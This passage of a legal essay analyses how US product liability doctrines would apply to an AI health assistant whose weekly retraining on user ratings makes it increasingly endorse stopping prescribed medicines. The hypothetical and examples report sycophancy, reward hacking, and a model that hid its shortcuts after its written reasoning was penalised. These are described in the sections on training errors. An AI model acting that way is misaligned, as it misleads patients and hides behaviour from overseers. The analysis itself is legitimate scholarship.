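Under the rule on components applied in *Garcia*, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating a sound component into the product, and the integration created the defect that caused the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character Technologies' model and supplied processors that the app could not have run without. The court let the claim proceed, but noted that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies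 merely to have used technology similar to what Google had made public. So a company that publishes an open model and takes no part in a customer's later training has a fairly good defence, unless the published model already had the fault.

Most American courts do not hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective device, because they regard the hospital as providing care rather than selling the devices it uses. They would probably treat a clinic that switches on the assistant's memory the same way. The clinic could still be negligent, for instance if it instructed the assistant to support whatever patients decide about their medicines.

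Under the Second Restatement, strict liability applies to a product that reaches the user without substantial change, which protects a maker when somebody else substantially alters the product after sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand by reaching through a hole that the factory had cut in a moulding machine's safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for the alteration. Courts in some other states, including New Jersey, ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service would struggle to show that it could not foresee fine-tuning, though it might not have foreseen a customer removing the safety training.

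Ratings change nothing until the developer trains on them, so they are not an alteration of this kind. A developer that trains on them is like a manufacturer that cut the hole itself because customers preferred machines without a gate. User misuse, which OpenAI has argued in its own defence, is a question of how to divide the blame.

If several companies worked on the system, an expert can rerun the patient's conversation on the version from each stage. Suppose a telehealth company fine-tunes the release version of the health assistant, and a clinic then adds its own instructions. In 1,000 runs of each version, the release version endorses stopping the drug 20 times, the fine-tuned version 500 times, and the fine-tuned version with the clinic's instructions 510 times. The fine-tuning is then the obvious place to look for the defect. If the figures were 20, 30 and 500, the expert would need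 to examine the clinic's instructions, although the developer and the telehealth company might still be at fault for selling a system that ordinary instructions could make dangerous.

### Whether each update is a new product

Under product law, courts judge whether a product was defective when it was sold or distributed, which for a car is the day it left the maker or dealer. The health assistant runs on the developer's computers, and a patient who opens it gets whichever version is live that day. *Garcia* does not settle whether a weekly update counts as a new product.

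If the assistant is a single product, distributed once at launch, the court would examine the launch version, which endorsed stopping a drug in 2 of every 10,000 conversations. The strict liability claim would not cover the eight updates, and the patient would have to show that the developer was careless in making them. A developer could therefore have a defence even if it let a safe system get worse after launch.

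It makes more sense to treat each update as a new product, distributed on the day of its release. The patient never used the launch version, and the developer trained and released the later one as it had the first. The court would examine the version that answered her, with its rate of 8 in 10,000, in light of what the developer could have known and done that week. It would judge the whole version rather than the latest change, even if the developer pointed out that the last update raised the rate only from 6.7 to 8.

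Aviation law offers a partial precedent. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most suits against makers of small aircraft after 18 years, but a replacement part starts a new 18-year period for harm it causes. In *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter* (2000), the Ninth Circuit treated a helicopter's flight manual as part of the aircraft, so a harmful revision of the manual could also start a new period. The Act sets time limits and does not define defects, but the case is an example of a court dating liability from a revision without treating the whole machine as new.

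Memory fits this scheme less well because a patient's stored history can change the system's answers even when the developer hasn't released a new version. A court could treat the memory feature as part of the version and ask whether that version was safe with the kinds of history it would foreseeably store.

When the defect arose could matter in the OpenAI cases. Tech Justice Law says its claims concern the design and deployment of GPT-4o, a name that covers several versions. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update it later withdrew. That update cannot have contributed to his death, so his parents will have to prove a defect in an earlier version.

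## Applying the manufacturing defect test

Under section 2(a) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design", however much care the maker took in preparing and marketing it. An injured patient would rather prove a manufacturing defect than a design defect, because the developer's care would be no defence and she would not have to show that a better design was available.

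The Texas Supreme Court applied a similar test strictly in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), reprinted in CALI's online casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. The rear axle of a three-month-old pickup truck had come loose. The owner said this caused his crash, but Ford said the crash had loosened the axle. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380, but the court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that the truck must deviate from its "specifications or planned output". Without that requirement, jurors might find a manufacturing defect when the complaint was really about the design, and the owner would not have to prove that a safer design existed.

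### Choosing the intended design

Ford has drawings that show how the axle should be attached, but a developer that retrains its system every week has no equivalent for the eighth version. The parties will therefore argue about what to compare that version with. They could use the learning procedure, the weights as first released, or the developer's published statement of how the system should behave. If the health assistant's training ran as planned, the choice of comparison largely decides the case.

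| Intended design | What counts as a departure | Monthly injuries from departures, after eight updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning procedure | An error in carrying out the training | 0 | $0 |
| The weights as first released | Any update | 6 | $1.2 million |
| The published statement | Any endorsement of stopping a drug | 8 | $1.6 million |

The learning procedure is the developer's plan for collecting ratings, weighting them, testing each version and releasing it. The eight updates followed that plan, so there was no departure, even though the assistant now endorses stopping a drug four times as often. The patient could reply that a maker is liable for a cracked bottle even if its plant followed every procedure, because courts compare the bottle with the one the maker intended. But the developer decided only how to produce the eighth version's weights, not what they should be,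 so there is no intended version to compare it with.

The weights as first released are at least a fixed baseline, but all training changes them, so every update is a departure, even one that makes the assistant safer. Suppose an update halves the monthly endorsements from 200 to 100, but 50 of those 100 come in conversations that the release version would have handled properly. The update has prevented 150 endorsements and added 50. A patient injured after one of the added 50 could still blame a departure from the original weights, and the developer's care would be no defence.

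Timing probably also rules out the original weights as a baseline. If the assistant is a single product distributed at launch, it matched those weights when it was distributed, and the test doesn't count later changes. If each update is a new product, the original weights belong to a different product.

Weights can still be used for the narrower purpose of checking whether the developer's servers ran the version it had approved. If they ran another, perhaps a candidate that had failed its tests, patients received something the developer never meant to release, which is about as close as software gets to a manufacturing defect like a cracked bottle.

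Some developers publish a statement of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Suppose the health assistant's developer has written that the assistant should never encourage a patient to stop a prescribed drug without consulting the prescriber. All 800 monthly endorsements then depart from the intended design, as did the 200 a month at release, before any patient had rated anything. If later training cut the rate to 1 in 10,000, the developer would still owe $200,000 a month. A competitor without a published statement would owe nothing under this test, however dangerous its assistant was.

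A court could look instead at the standard the developer set for releasing a version. Suppose the developer's internal rules allowed no more than 3 endorsements in 10,000. With the rate growing by about 19% a week, the version after the third update would reach 3.4 and exceed the limit, as would every later version. The patient might argue that the developer should be liable for each harmful answer, just as bottle makers are liable for each cracked bottle even though they expect a few in every million. But a cracked bottle differs from the others in the crate, while everyone who used the assistant that week used the same version. If the court treated each answer as a separate unit, her claim would again be about what one answer said, and the court in *Garcia* left claims about ideas and expressions outside product law.

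A release standard seems the most workable baseline, but the developer writes it. If the developer allowed 10 endorsements in 10,000, or set no limit, the system would have no manufacturing defect on these facts. The patient would have to argue that the limit, or the lack of one, was a bad design choice.

### Errors in the training process

The manufacturing defect test works well when training did something that the developer had not planned. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an early example. The researchers were training a language model on people's ratings of its text when a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what raters liked least. The text stayed fluent, instead of becoming gibberish as it usually would have, because the same bug reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language.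 Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

If the health assistant's developer released a weekly update that mistakenly counted a thumbs-down as approval, patients who rejected dangerous advice would make it more common. No plausible account of the intended design includes that. It would also be wrong to say that the users taught the assistant to give this advice, because their feedback was against it.

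A different result in the same paper looks more like the health assistant's problem. The researchers also trained a model to summarise articles, and it learned to copy whole sentences from them. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying, and raters strongly preferred the copied summaries to ones people had written. The training worked as planned, but the ratings did not measure what the researchers wanted. Someone harmed by such a mismatch would have a complaint about the design.

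Whether bad ratings cause a manufacturing defect can depend on which ratings the developer planned to use. Ziegler and colleagues trained on ratings as they arrived, so some of an unreliable rater's work might already have gone into training by the time anyone identified the rater. A version of the health assistant trained on ratings from automated accounts departs from the plan if the developer meant to exclude those ratings and a fault let them through, but not if the developer meant to accept every rating.

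In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts fell by 61% during this small training run, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not exposed to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

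The run was not part of any production model, so no customer could have a claim over it. In a product, an error like this would be a manufacturing defect, because the developer never meant to penalise the reasoning. It would also be hard to discover, because someone reading the model's reasoning would see fewer admitted shortcuts and might conclude that the model was improving.

Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes a hypothetical manufacturer that tells customers its system for reading MRI scans will learn from radiologists who independently review a random sample of images. Through an oversight, the manufacturer never builds the feature, and the system improves more slowly than it otherwise would have. Brookings suggests that a plaintiff could allege both misrepresentation and a manufacturing defect. Every copy lacks the feature, which is unusual for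 a manufacturing defect, but section 2(a) requires only a departure from the intended design.

Causation would be difficult to prove in that case. A patient whose tumour was missed would have to show that the system would have found it by that date if it had learned from the radiologists, but no such version of the system exists for an expert to test.

Brookings treats the MRI reader differently if it learns as planned but gets better at finding some abnormalities and significantly worse at finding others. The claim is then for a design defect, because the designers could have built a system that avoided the trade-off. The health assistant fits this second example, unless the patient finds an error in the training. Her lawyer should therefore ask early for each update's code changes, training settings and data filters, along with the developer's written plan for them.

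### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

A patient who cannot find an error may ask the court to infer a defect. Section 3 of the Third Restatement allows this without proof of a specific flaw if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and a defect that existed at the time of sale or distribution was at least part of the cause.

Not every state accepts this rule. In *Ledesma*, the Texas court wrote that a malfunction alone is generally not enough to prove a defect. Hecht had already written in a separate 2004 opinion in *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway* that section 3 "does not accurately restate Texas law".

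Elsewhere, the patient's access to the system may determine whether she can use the doctrine. Porter (2026) considered this question for the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit in *Millentine Coates v. Ford Motor Company*. Coates alleged that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer went off without cause in 2016 and made her crash. Her expert proposed taking apart the airbag control unit, but nobody did. The court held that she could not use the malfunction doctrine when the product was available for her to inspect, although it acknowledged that courts are split on this. She would have lost anyway, because the fault might have come from the car's 14 years of use, its three owners or its several repairs.

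The product's history would be less of an obstacle for the health assistant's patient than it was in the car case. Porter reasoned that inferring a manufacturer's responsibility is usually speculative because the product has left the manufacturer's control. The assistant, however, runs on the developer's computers, no outsider repairs it, and a new version replaces it every week. Similar incidents also count as circumstantial evidence, and the same version may have given other patients the same advice.

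Inspection is a bigger obstacle for the patient if the developer has kept good records. A court that follows *Coates* would expect her expert to test the archived version. The patient could reply that the weights are unreadable, so having them is no better than having nothing. Coates made a similar argument about crash data that her car had failed to record, and lost because she could still have examined other parts of the airbag system. Rerunning the archived model would give the patient the same sort of opportunity. If the developer has deleted the version or refuses access to it, she has a much stronger case for using the doctrine.

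She would also have to show that such advice ordinarily results from a defect. *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), a commentary by the defence law firm Faegre Drinker, reports a case in which the court rejected the doctrine because the failure was a known risk of the product. Developers commonly warn that chatbots make mistakes, and the health assistant's release version already gave the dangerous advice occasionally, so one transcript is weak evidence of a defect. A fourfold increase in such advice is much better evidence, but a patient who can prove it has probably had the access that would make the doctrine unavailable.

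### Whose expectations define a malfunction

In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that the Third Restatement defines malfunctions in the wrong way for AI. In his reading, it treats them, like manufacturing defects, as departures from what the maker intended. This works for an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. An airbag that meets those specifications has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt.

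In Geistfeld's view, AI safety measures are different because developers typically code them as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended result is therefore safety, and every harm the measure was meant to prevent counts as a malfunction. The developer is strictly liable no matter how careful it was or how unavoidable the failure was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

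To see how the tax would work, suppose the health assistant's developer adds a filter that blocks 90% of the 800 monthly endorsements. The filter prevents 7.2 injuries a month, which would have cost $1.44 million, and misses 80 endorsements, which cause 0.8 injuries at a cost of $160,000. If the filter's purpose defines the intended design, each of those 80 endorsements is a malfunction and the developer pays the $160,000. A developer with no filter and no stated safety goal pays nothing under this test, although it could still face negligence or design defect claims.

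Geistfeld would return to an older basis for strict liability, which he finds in section 402A of the Second Restatement. On this view, a product malfunctions if it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned of the inherent dangers expect some risk, so an injury alone would not prove a malfunction.

His criticism applies better to a filter than to training on ratings. Training rewarded the health assistant for high ratings, and it got them. If a court inferred the developer's intent from that reward, the advice to stop a drug would not depart from that intent, and a definition based on intent would produce too little liability rather than too much.

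Under Geistfeld's alternative, the court would look only at how dangerously the assistant performed, not at whether ratings, an engineer or a bug had produced the advice. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the training had gone to plan. Patients' expectations are less clear. Hardly anyone expects a health assistant to endorse stopping a blood thinner, so if the court considers that answer alone, much depends on the warning. If it considers the version as a whole, it might decide that a warned patient accepts a rate of 2 in 10,000 but not an unannounced rise to 8. That would be sensible, but a court could hardly use patients' expectations to decide what to do about a rise to 4.

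Also in 2026, Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposed a malfunction doctrine for negligence claims. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way would have enough evidence of carelessness to reach the jury. The jury could then find, without expert testimony, that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, but it would not have to.

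The proposal extends *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the rule under which a passer-by hit by a barrel of flour falling from a warehouse window could sue without proving how it fell. One version of the rule depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control does little to distinguish careless AI developers from careful ones, and prefers to define the kinds of behaviour that suggest carelessness. A model might count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious for a person to do, such as committing a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong like fraud). It might also count as malfunctioning if it violated a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties.

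Part of the reason is that experts are hard to find. Many of the leading independent organisations that test models have staff who once worked for the developers and may still own shares in them. They also depend on developers for access to the models, so they have reason not to testify against those developers.

The test based on unlawful conduct would not help the health assistant's patient much, since a friend who carelessly agreed that she should stop her medicine would not ordinarily have committed a crime or an intentional tort. The test based on safety expectations fits her case well. She could show the jury the transcript and argue that a health assistant should have told her to speak to her doctor first. This would be especially valuable in states such as Tennessee and Ohio, where she may have no strict liability claim. But she would still need to prove that the carelessness caused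 her injury.

The developer could still argue to the jury that users taught the assistant to give this advice, that it had no reason to expect patients to reward it, and that its tests had found nothing. The patient could answer that OpenAI had described a similar problem with user ratings in 2025, and that small tests often miss advice this rare. If the developer had run tests large enough to detect the change but missed it by chance, a jury might well excuse it. Under Geistfeld's standard, the developer would still be liable if the assistant had performed more dangerously than patients expected.

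## Applying the design defect test

A patient who finds no error in the training has to argue that the developer's design was unsafe. American courts have two tests for such a claim: risk-utility and consumer expectations.

### The two tests

Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". This is a strict form of the risk-utility test. Sharkey (2024) writes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that most American courts now use some kind of risk-utility test, but that the requirement to show an alternative design has not spread widely. A plaintiff who can show an alternative design is still in a much better position.

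Weighing everything good and bad about a product would be unmanageable for a court. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, favours a narrower comparison from the American scholar David Owen, which weighs only the change that the plaintiff proposes. The court weighs the foreseeable accidents like the plaintiff's that the change would prevent, across the whole product line, against the money spent, any usefulness the product loses and any new dangers the change creates.

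The consumer expectations test comes from section 402A of the Second Restatement, published in 1965. A product fails the test if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the plaintiff does not have to propose a safer design.

California lets a plaintiff win under either test. The state's supreme court set that rule in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which falling lumber hit a man operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground. It also held that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. These holdings matter for the coordinated ChatGPT cases, which are in a California court.

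*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer expectations test to cases in which jurors can tell from everyday experience that a design is unsafe. The driver in *Soule* broke her ankles when a collision pushed her car's front wheel back into the floor. People expect a car not to explode at a traffic light, but they don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in a crash, so a case like hers needs experts and the risk-utility test.

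The patient who used the health assistant could compare the answer she received to the exploding car, but *Garcia* is an obstacle to a claim about one answer. If she argues instead that 8 endorsements in 10,000 conversations is too many, she has to use the risk-utility test, because jurors have no everyday experience of such rates.

Nguyen proposes modelling Australia's defect test on California's. Under Australian law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, a test Nguyen thinks works badly for AI. People often don't know how safe a system should be, or they expect too much because of hype. If a danger becomes well known, a court may decide that users accepted it, so a developer could reduce its liability by disclosing a fault instead of fixing it. Nguyen would keep the consumer expectations test for simple products and for AI covered by clear technical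 standards, and would use a risk-utility test for complex systems without such standards. The risk-utility test would apply to the health assistant unless a regulator or standards body had set a limit on how often it may endorse stopping a drug.

### Treating the learning procedure as the design

Under either test, the court has to decide what the design is. For the health assistant, the best candidate is the learning procedure, because people chose it and nobody chose the eighth version's weights. Nguyen's examples of design elements in AI include training data and decision-making rules, which supports this reading. The design defect test lets the patient argue that the procedure was a bad one, whereas under the manufacturing defect test the developer could win by showing that it had followed its procedure.

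The harmful answers are then evidence about the training procedure. The fourfold rise in these answers is the strongest evidence against training on ratings if it disappears when an expert repeats the updates without the ratings.

This approach also helps establish when the defect arose. In an article for CLM, an association of insurance claims and litigation professionals, the defence lawyer Frank Ramos expects manufacturers to argue that their product was sound when they sold it and that outside inputs changed it later. If a court treats the assistant as a single product distributed at launch, that argument could defeat a claim about the eighth version. But the developer had decided at launch to retrain every week on ratings, so a defect in that procedure was there from the beginning.

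The developer could reasonably object that product law judges products, and that a well-made car is not defective just because it came from a badly run factory. But the court would still be judging a product, because it would compare the version that answered the patient with the version that a better procedure would have produced by the same week. If both versions endorse stopping a drug equally often, the patient's claim fails, however careless the procedure looks.

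The fact that the ratings came from users does not help the developer much either. Sharkey cites *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that makers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. That was a maritime case about warnings, so it does not decide anything about design, but it shows that a manufacturer can be responsible for a danger that arises from what others foreseeably do with its product. The health assistant's developer is in a weaker position than those manufacturers because the developer itself trained the assistant on the ratings.

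The risk must still have been foreseeable. A developer that began training on ratings in 2026 would struggle to deny that it was, since OpenAI published its accounts of GPT-4o in 2025.

### Alternative designs for a feedback loop

The patient could propose at least six changes to the procedure.

| Alternative | What the developer would do | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the weight of ratings | Cap their influence relative to signals for accuracy and safety | Slower improvement in what users like |
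| Filter the signals | Drop ratings that reward dangerous advice before training | Review work, lost data and possibly new habits that evade the filter |
| Test each update before release | Compare it with the release version on medication questions | Computing, clinicians to grade answers, and delay |
| Staged rollout | Give the update to a small share of users first | Delay, with the first users bearing the risk |
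| Exclude vulnerable topics | Ignore ratings from conversations about medication | The assistant stops learning from useful corrections on those topics |
| Freeze the model | Stop updating it | All later improvements, including safety fixes |

A cap on ratings may reduce the harm by less than the size of the cap suggests. In Meta's experiment with Love reactions, the moderate weighting produced about a third of the heavy weighting's gain in those reactions, but more than 60% of its increase in goodbyes. Filtering can create what Owen would count as a new danger, as when it led Williams and colleagues' booking assistant to talk users out of booking.

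Testing works only if the developer compares the right versions. A developer that compared each update only with the previous one could pass every test while the rate of endorsements quadrupled. In the first week, the rate rises from 2 to roughly 2.4 per 10,000, and the developer would need about 2.4 million conversations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The assistant has fewer conversations than that in two months. Comparing the eighth version with the release version takes only about 22,000 conversations for each, because the difference in rates is much larger.

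The test can be smaller if the developer knows which conversations to test. If all the added endorsements go to the tenth of patients who complain of side effects, the rate in that group rises from 2 to 62 per 10,000. About 1,400 conversations with such patients would then be enough for each version. A patient's expert could fairly ask why the developer had tested ordinary questions when patients with side effects were the most likely to reward bad advice.

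A staged rollout is weaker on its own. If 5% of users received an update, they would have roughly 12,000 medication conversations in a week. The eighth version would endorse stopping a drug about nine times in those conversations, and the release version two or three times. Someone would have to read the conversations to notice the difference, and any injuries might appear only after the rollout had finished.

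Excluding medication conversations from training, which looks like the most direct solution, might not work because the assistant could learn from other topics that patients like agreement and then agree with them about medicines too. In much the same way, the goblin references in OpenAI's models spread beyond the personality whose training had rewarded them.

### The risk-utility calculation

Suppose the patient proposes two of these changes, testing each update and limiting the weight of ratings. Together they would cost $300,000 a month and reduce the added injuries from 6 to 1. Preventing five injuries at $200,000 each would save $1 million. The developer left out changes worth more than three times their cost, so the design fails the test.

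If the two changes cost $1.1 million a month instead, they would cost $100,000 more than they save. Section 2(b) does not require a developer to prevent every injury it can, so leaving out the changes would not make the design defective, even though five more people would be injured each month.

The patient may still be able to propose something cheaper. Suppose the cap on ratings accounts for $50,000 of the $1.1 million and would by itself cut the added injuries from 6 to 3. It would then prevent $600,000 worth of injuries for $50,000, and the design would fail the test after all. A developer that shows the whole package was too expensive therefore also has to be ready to defend leaving out each part.

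However, a cheaper alternative makes causation harder to prove. After eight updates there are 8 injuries a month, including the 2 that the release version would have caused. The full package would have prevented 5 of the 8, so there is a 62.5% chance that it would have prevented this patient's injury. The cap alone would have prevented 3 of the 8, or 37.5%, which is below the more-likely-than-not threshold. The patient could prove that the design was defective and still lose, unless her expert reran her conversation on a version trained with the cap and found that that version seldom gave the same answer.

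Learning may also prevent injuries. Suppose the eight updates made the assistant better at recognising emergencies, preventing 8 injuries a month, a benefit of $1.6 million. The developer could say that the updates prevent 8 injuries a month and add only 6, so the patient is challenging a system that makes people safer overall. This argument defeats a proposal to freeze the model, because freezing it would avoid $1.2 million in injuries but give up $1.6 million in benefits.

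It does not defeat a proposal that keeps the benefits. The result depends on how many of the 8 prevented injuries would occur if the developer tested its updates and limited the weight of ratings.

| Alternative | Cost per month | Injury costs saved per month | Does leaving it out fail the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and limit, with all 8 injuries still prevented | $300,000 | $1.0 million | Yes |
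| Test and limit, with only 5 still prevented | $300,000 + $600,000 = $900,000 | $1.0 million | Yes, narrowly |
| Test and limit, with only 4 still prevented | $300,000 + $800,000 = $1.1 million | $1.0 million | No |
| Freeze the model, with none still prevented | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | No |

The developer probably has the best evidence on this, because it can measure how well each version recognises emergencies. A developer that never checked whether the ratings caused the improvement will find it hard to show that limiting them would have made the system worse at recognising emergencies.

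The period that the court examines can also change the result. Just after the first update, there are only about 0.4 added injuries a month, costing roughly $76,000, and $300,000 of precautions looks excessive. But under Owen's test, the court considers the product line over a substantial period. Over the first eight weeks, the added injuries average about 2.7 a month and cost $543,000. If the precautions prevent five-sixths of them, as they do after the eighth update, they save about $450,000 a month, which is still more than they cost.

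Critics object that this calculation brings negligence into strict liability. They are largely right, because the court asks under both doctrines whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under strict liability, however, the patient does not have to show how the developer's staff behaved, so a developer could lose even if its engineers had worked diligently but never considered limiting the ratings.

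### Proposing an alternative to an opaque model

A defendant may argue that the patient cannot meet the test because no expert can identify which of the assistant's billions of weights led it to endorse stopping the drug, or say what those weights should have been.

Ramos describes plaintiffs who respond to this argument by treating the opacity itself as the defect. They can propose an interpretable model, a log of the factors behind each decision, or a human override for when the system's confidence is low. He answers that interpretable models are often less accurate, and that a simple model that misses a tumour is not a reasonable alternative to an opaque one that finds it. He is right about that trade-off. More basically, an explanation of why the health assistant gave bad advice would not have stopped the patient from following it.

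The claimant can propose a different learning procedure without proposing new weights or a more readable model. Staff can read and change the procedure's weighting of ratings, its data filters and its tests before release. Experts can judge such a change by its results, just as doctors can establish that a lower dose of a drug causes fewer strokes without knowing everything the drug does in the body.

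She still has to prove what the change would have achieved, which is harder because the model is opaque. Nobody can calculate from its weights that a cap would have cut the added injuries from 6 to 3. Someone has to repeat the eight updates with the cap and count the endorsements, which may be far too expensive for one patient. She could look for the developer's own experiments, because a company choosing how heavily to count ratings may well have trained versions that counted them more or less heavily, as Meta did. If there are none, an expert could test the cap on a smaller model, although the developer would dispute how well the results apply to the real one.

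If nobody has run the experiments, the burden of proof could therefore decide the case. In California, *Barker* puts that burden on the developer once the patient has shown causation, while a state that follows section 2(b) strictly leaves it on the patient.

### What courts have done with systems that learn from engagement

The closest comparison is social media recommendation systems, which learn from clicks, viewing time and other signs of engagement. Plaintiffs have recently won several large cases about the design of these platforms, but learning was a smaller part of the rulings than the headlines suggest.

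In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube and had failed to warn of the risks. The plaintiff, a young woman known as K.G.M., said she had become addicted as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. Her lawyers had complained about infinite scrolling, autoplaying videos and recommendation systems that select material to hold users' attention, according to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*.

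The jury could not fully decide the last of these complaints. Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, reports that the court told jurors they could not hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to the plaintiff. This instruction followed from Section 230 and limited jurors to considering features of the platforms' design or operation, so the verdict does not establish that a system is defective because it learned from engagement.

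Before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl had assessed the features one by one, separating those related to publishing content, which Section 230 might protect, from others such as the timing of notifications, which it might not (Fortune, 2026). In June she upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Jury selection in a second test trial, against Meta and Snap, began in October.

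The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt more directly with a recommendation algorithm in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which Daily Journal discusses alongside Kuhl's rulings. A 10-year-old girl had died after TikTok showed her videos of a self-asphyxiation challenge. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression. That reasoning helps plaintiffs with Section 230, but it also lets platforms argue that the First Amendment protects their recommendations.

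New Mexico won twice against Meta in 2026, on other legal grounds. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for misleading the public about child safety, and in August a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million for creating a public nuisance. PBS reports that he also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restricted AI chatbots and required warnings, and that Meta plans to appeal. According to a summary of a Reuters report on the website AskFuzz, he did not order changes to the recommendation algorithm, because he thought that would probably raise First Amendment and Section 230 problems.

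Later that month Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Its commitments include a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers and an independent auditor. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists an option for users under 18 to have a feed without algorithmic personalisation. A federal judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

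The feed option is close to an alternative design for a system that learns from engagement, and once Meta offers it, other companies will find it harder to claim that such a design is impossible. But the settlement is not a ruling that the old feed was defective. The states had sued under consumer protection and child privacy laws, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that the agreement sets no standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions and leaves individuals free to bring their own claims. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports concerns that some of the terms would not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or court order had required them.

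The health assistant case differs most from K.G.M.'s in how the harm happens. K.G.M. could argue that endless scrolling would have harmed her whatever she watched, but the patient cannot make that argument about the assistant's design, because she would have been fine if it had told her to call her doctor. The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for social media, where Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, already thinks it is "illusory".

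On the other hand, the health assistant's developer wrote the dangerous content, whereas Meta and Google mostly showed people what others had posted. Batt (2026), in *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*, argues that this gives AI companies weaker defences under both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Batt works for Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, and overstates the speech ruling in *Garcia*, where the court only declined to treat the output as speech at that stage. The Section 230 point is stronger, and it means a jury might be free to consider the learning itself, which Kuhl's jury could not.

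A recommendation system learns largely from the person it later harms, so the company can blame that person's choices, whereas the health assistant learns from pooled ratings, and the injured patient may never have rated anything. She can also ask an expert to compare two versions of the assistant on the same question, while K.G.M. had to separate the effects of years of scrolling from those of everything else in her childhood.

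## Warnings and the learned intermediary doctrine

A patient who cannot show that the developer should have trained the health assistant differently may still argue that the developer should have warned someone. A maker must warn of dangers it knows about or could reasonably have discovered. The developer would probably answer that it had warned the clinic. Whether that is enough depends mostly on a rule courts developed for prescription drugs.

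### The rule for prescription drugs

Makers of most products have to warn the people who use them, but the maker of a prescription drug can usually meet its duty by warning the doctor who prescribes it. Manufacturers now rely on this rule, called the learned intermediary doctrine. The name apparently comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish*, an Eighth Circuit federal appeals court decision that courts usually date to 1966. Maxine Cornish sued over chloroquine, a malaria drug that Sterling had begun selling for arthritis as well. *Krug v. Sterling Drug*, another case about the drug, describes how it collects in the pigment of the eye and damages sight. Cornish won $80,000 because Sterling had failed to warn doctors. The court reasoned that a properly warned doctor would have had a good chance of preventing the injury.

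Section 6(d) of the Third Restatement states the modern rule. The maker of a prescription drug or medical device must give reasonable warnings to health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". The maker must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position.

The rule assumes that the professional understands the risk, exercises independent judgement and knows the patient. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* gives a similar list. A doctor who reads that a painkiller can cause bleeding, and remembers that her patient has an ulcer, can choose another drug, which a leaflet could not do for the patient.

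The doctrine is a defence only to claims about warnings, so a clinic's patient could still allege a manufacturing or design defect.

### Where the doctrine stops

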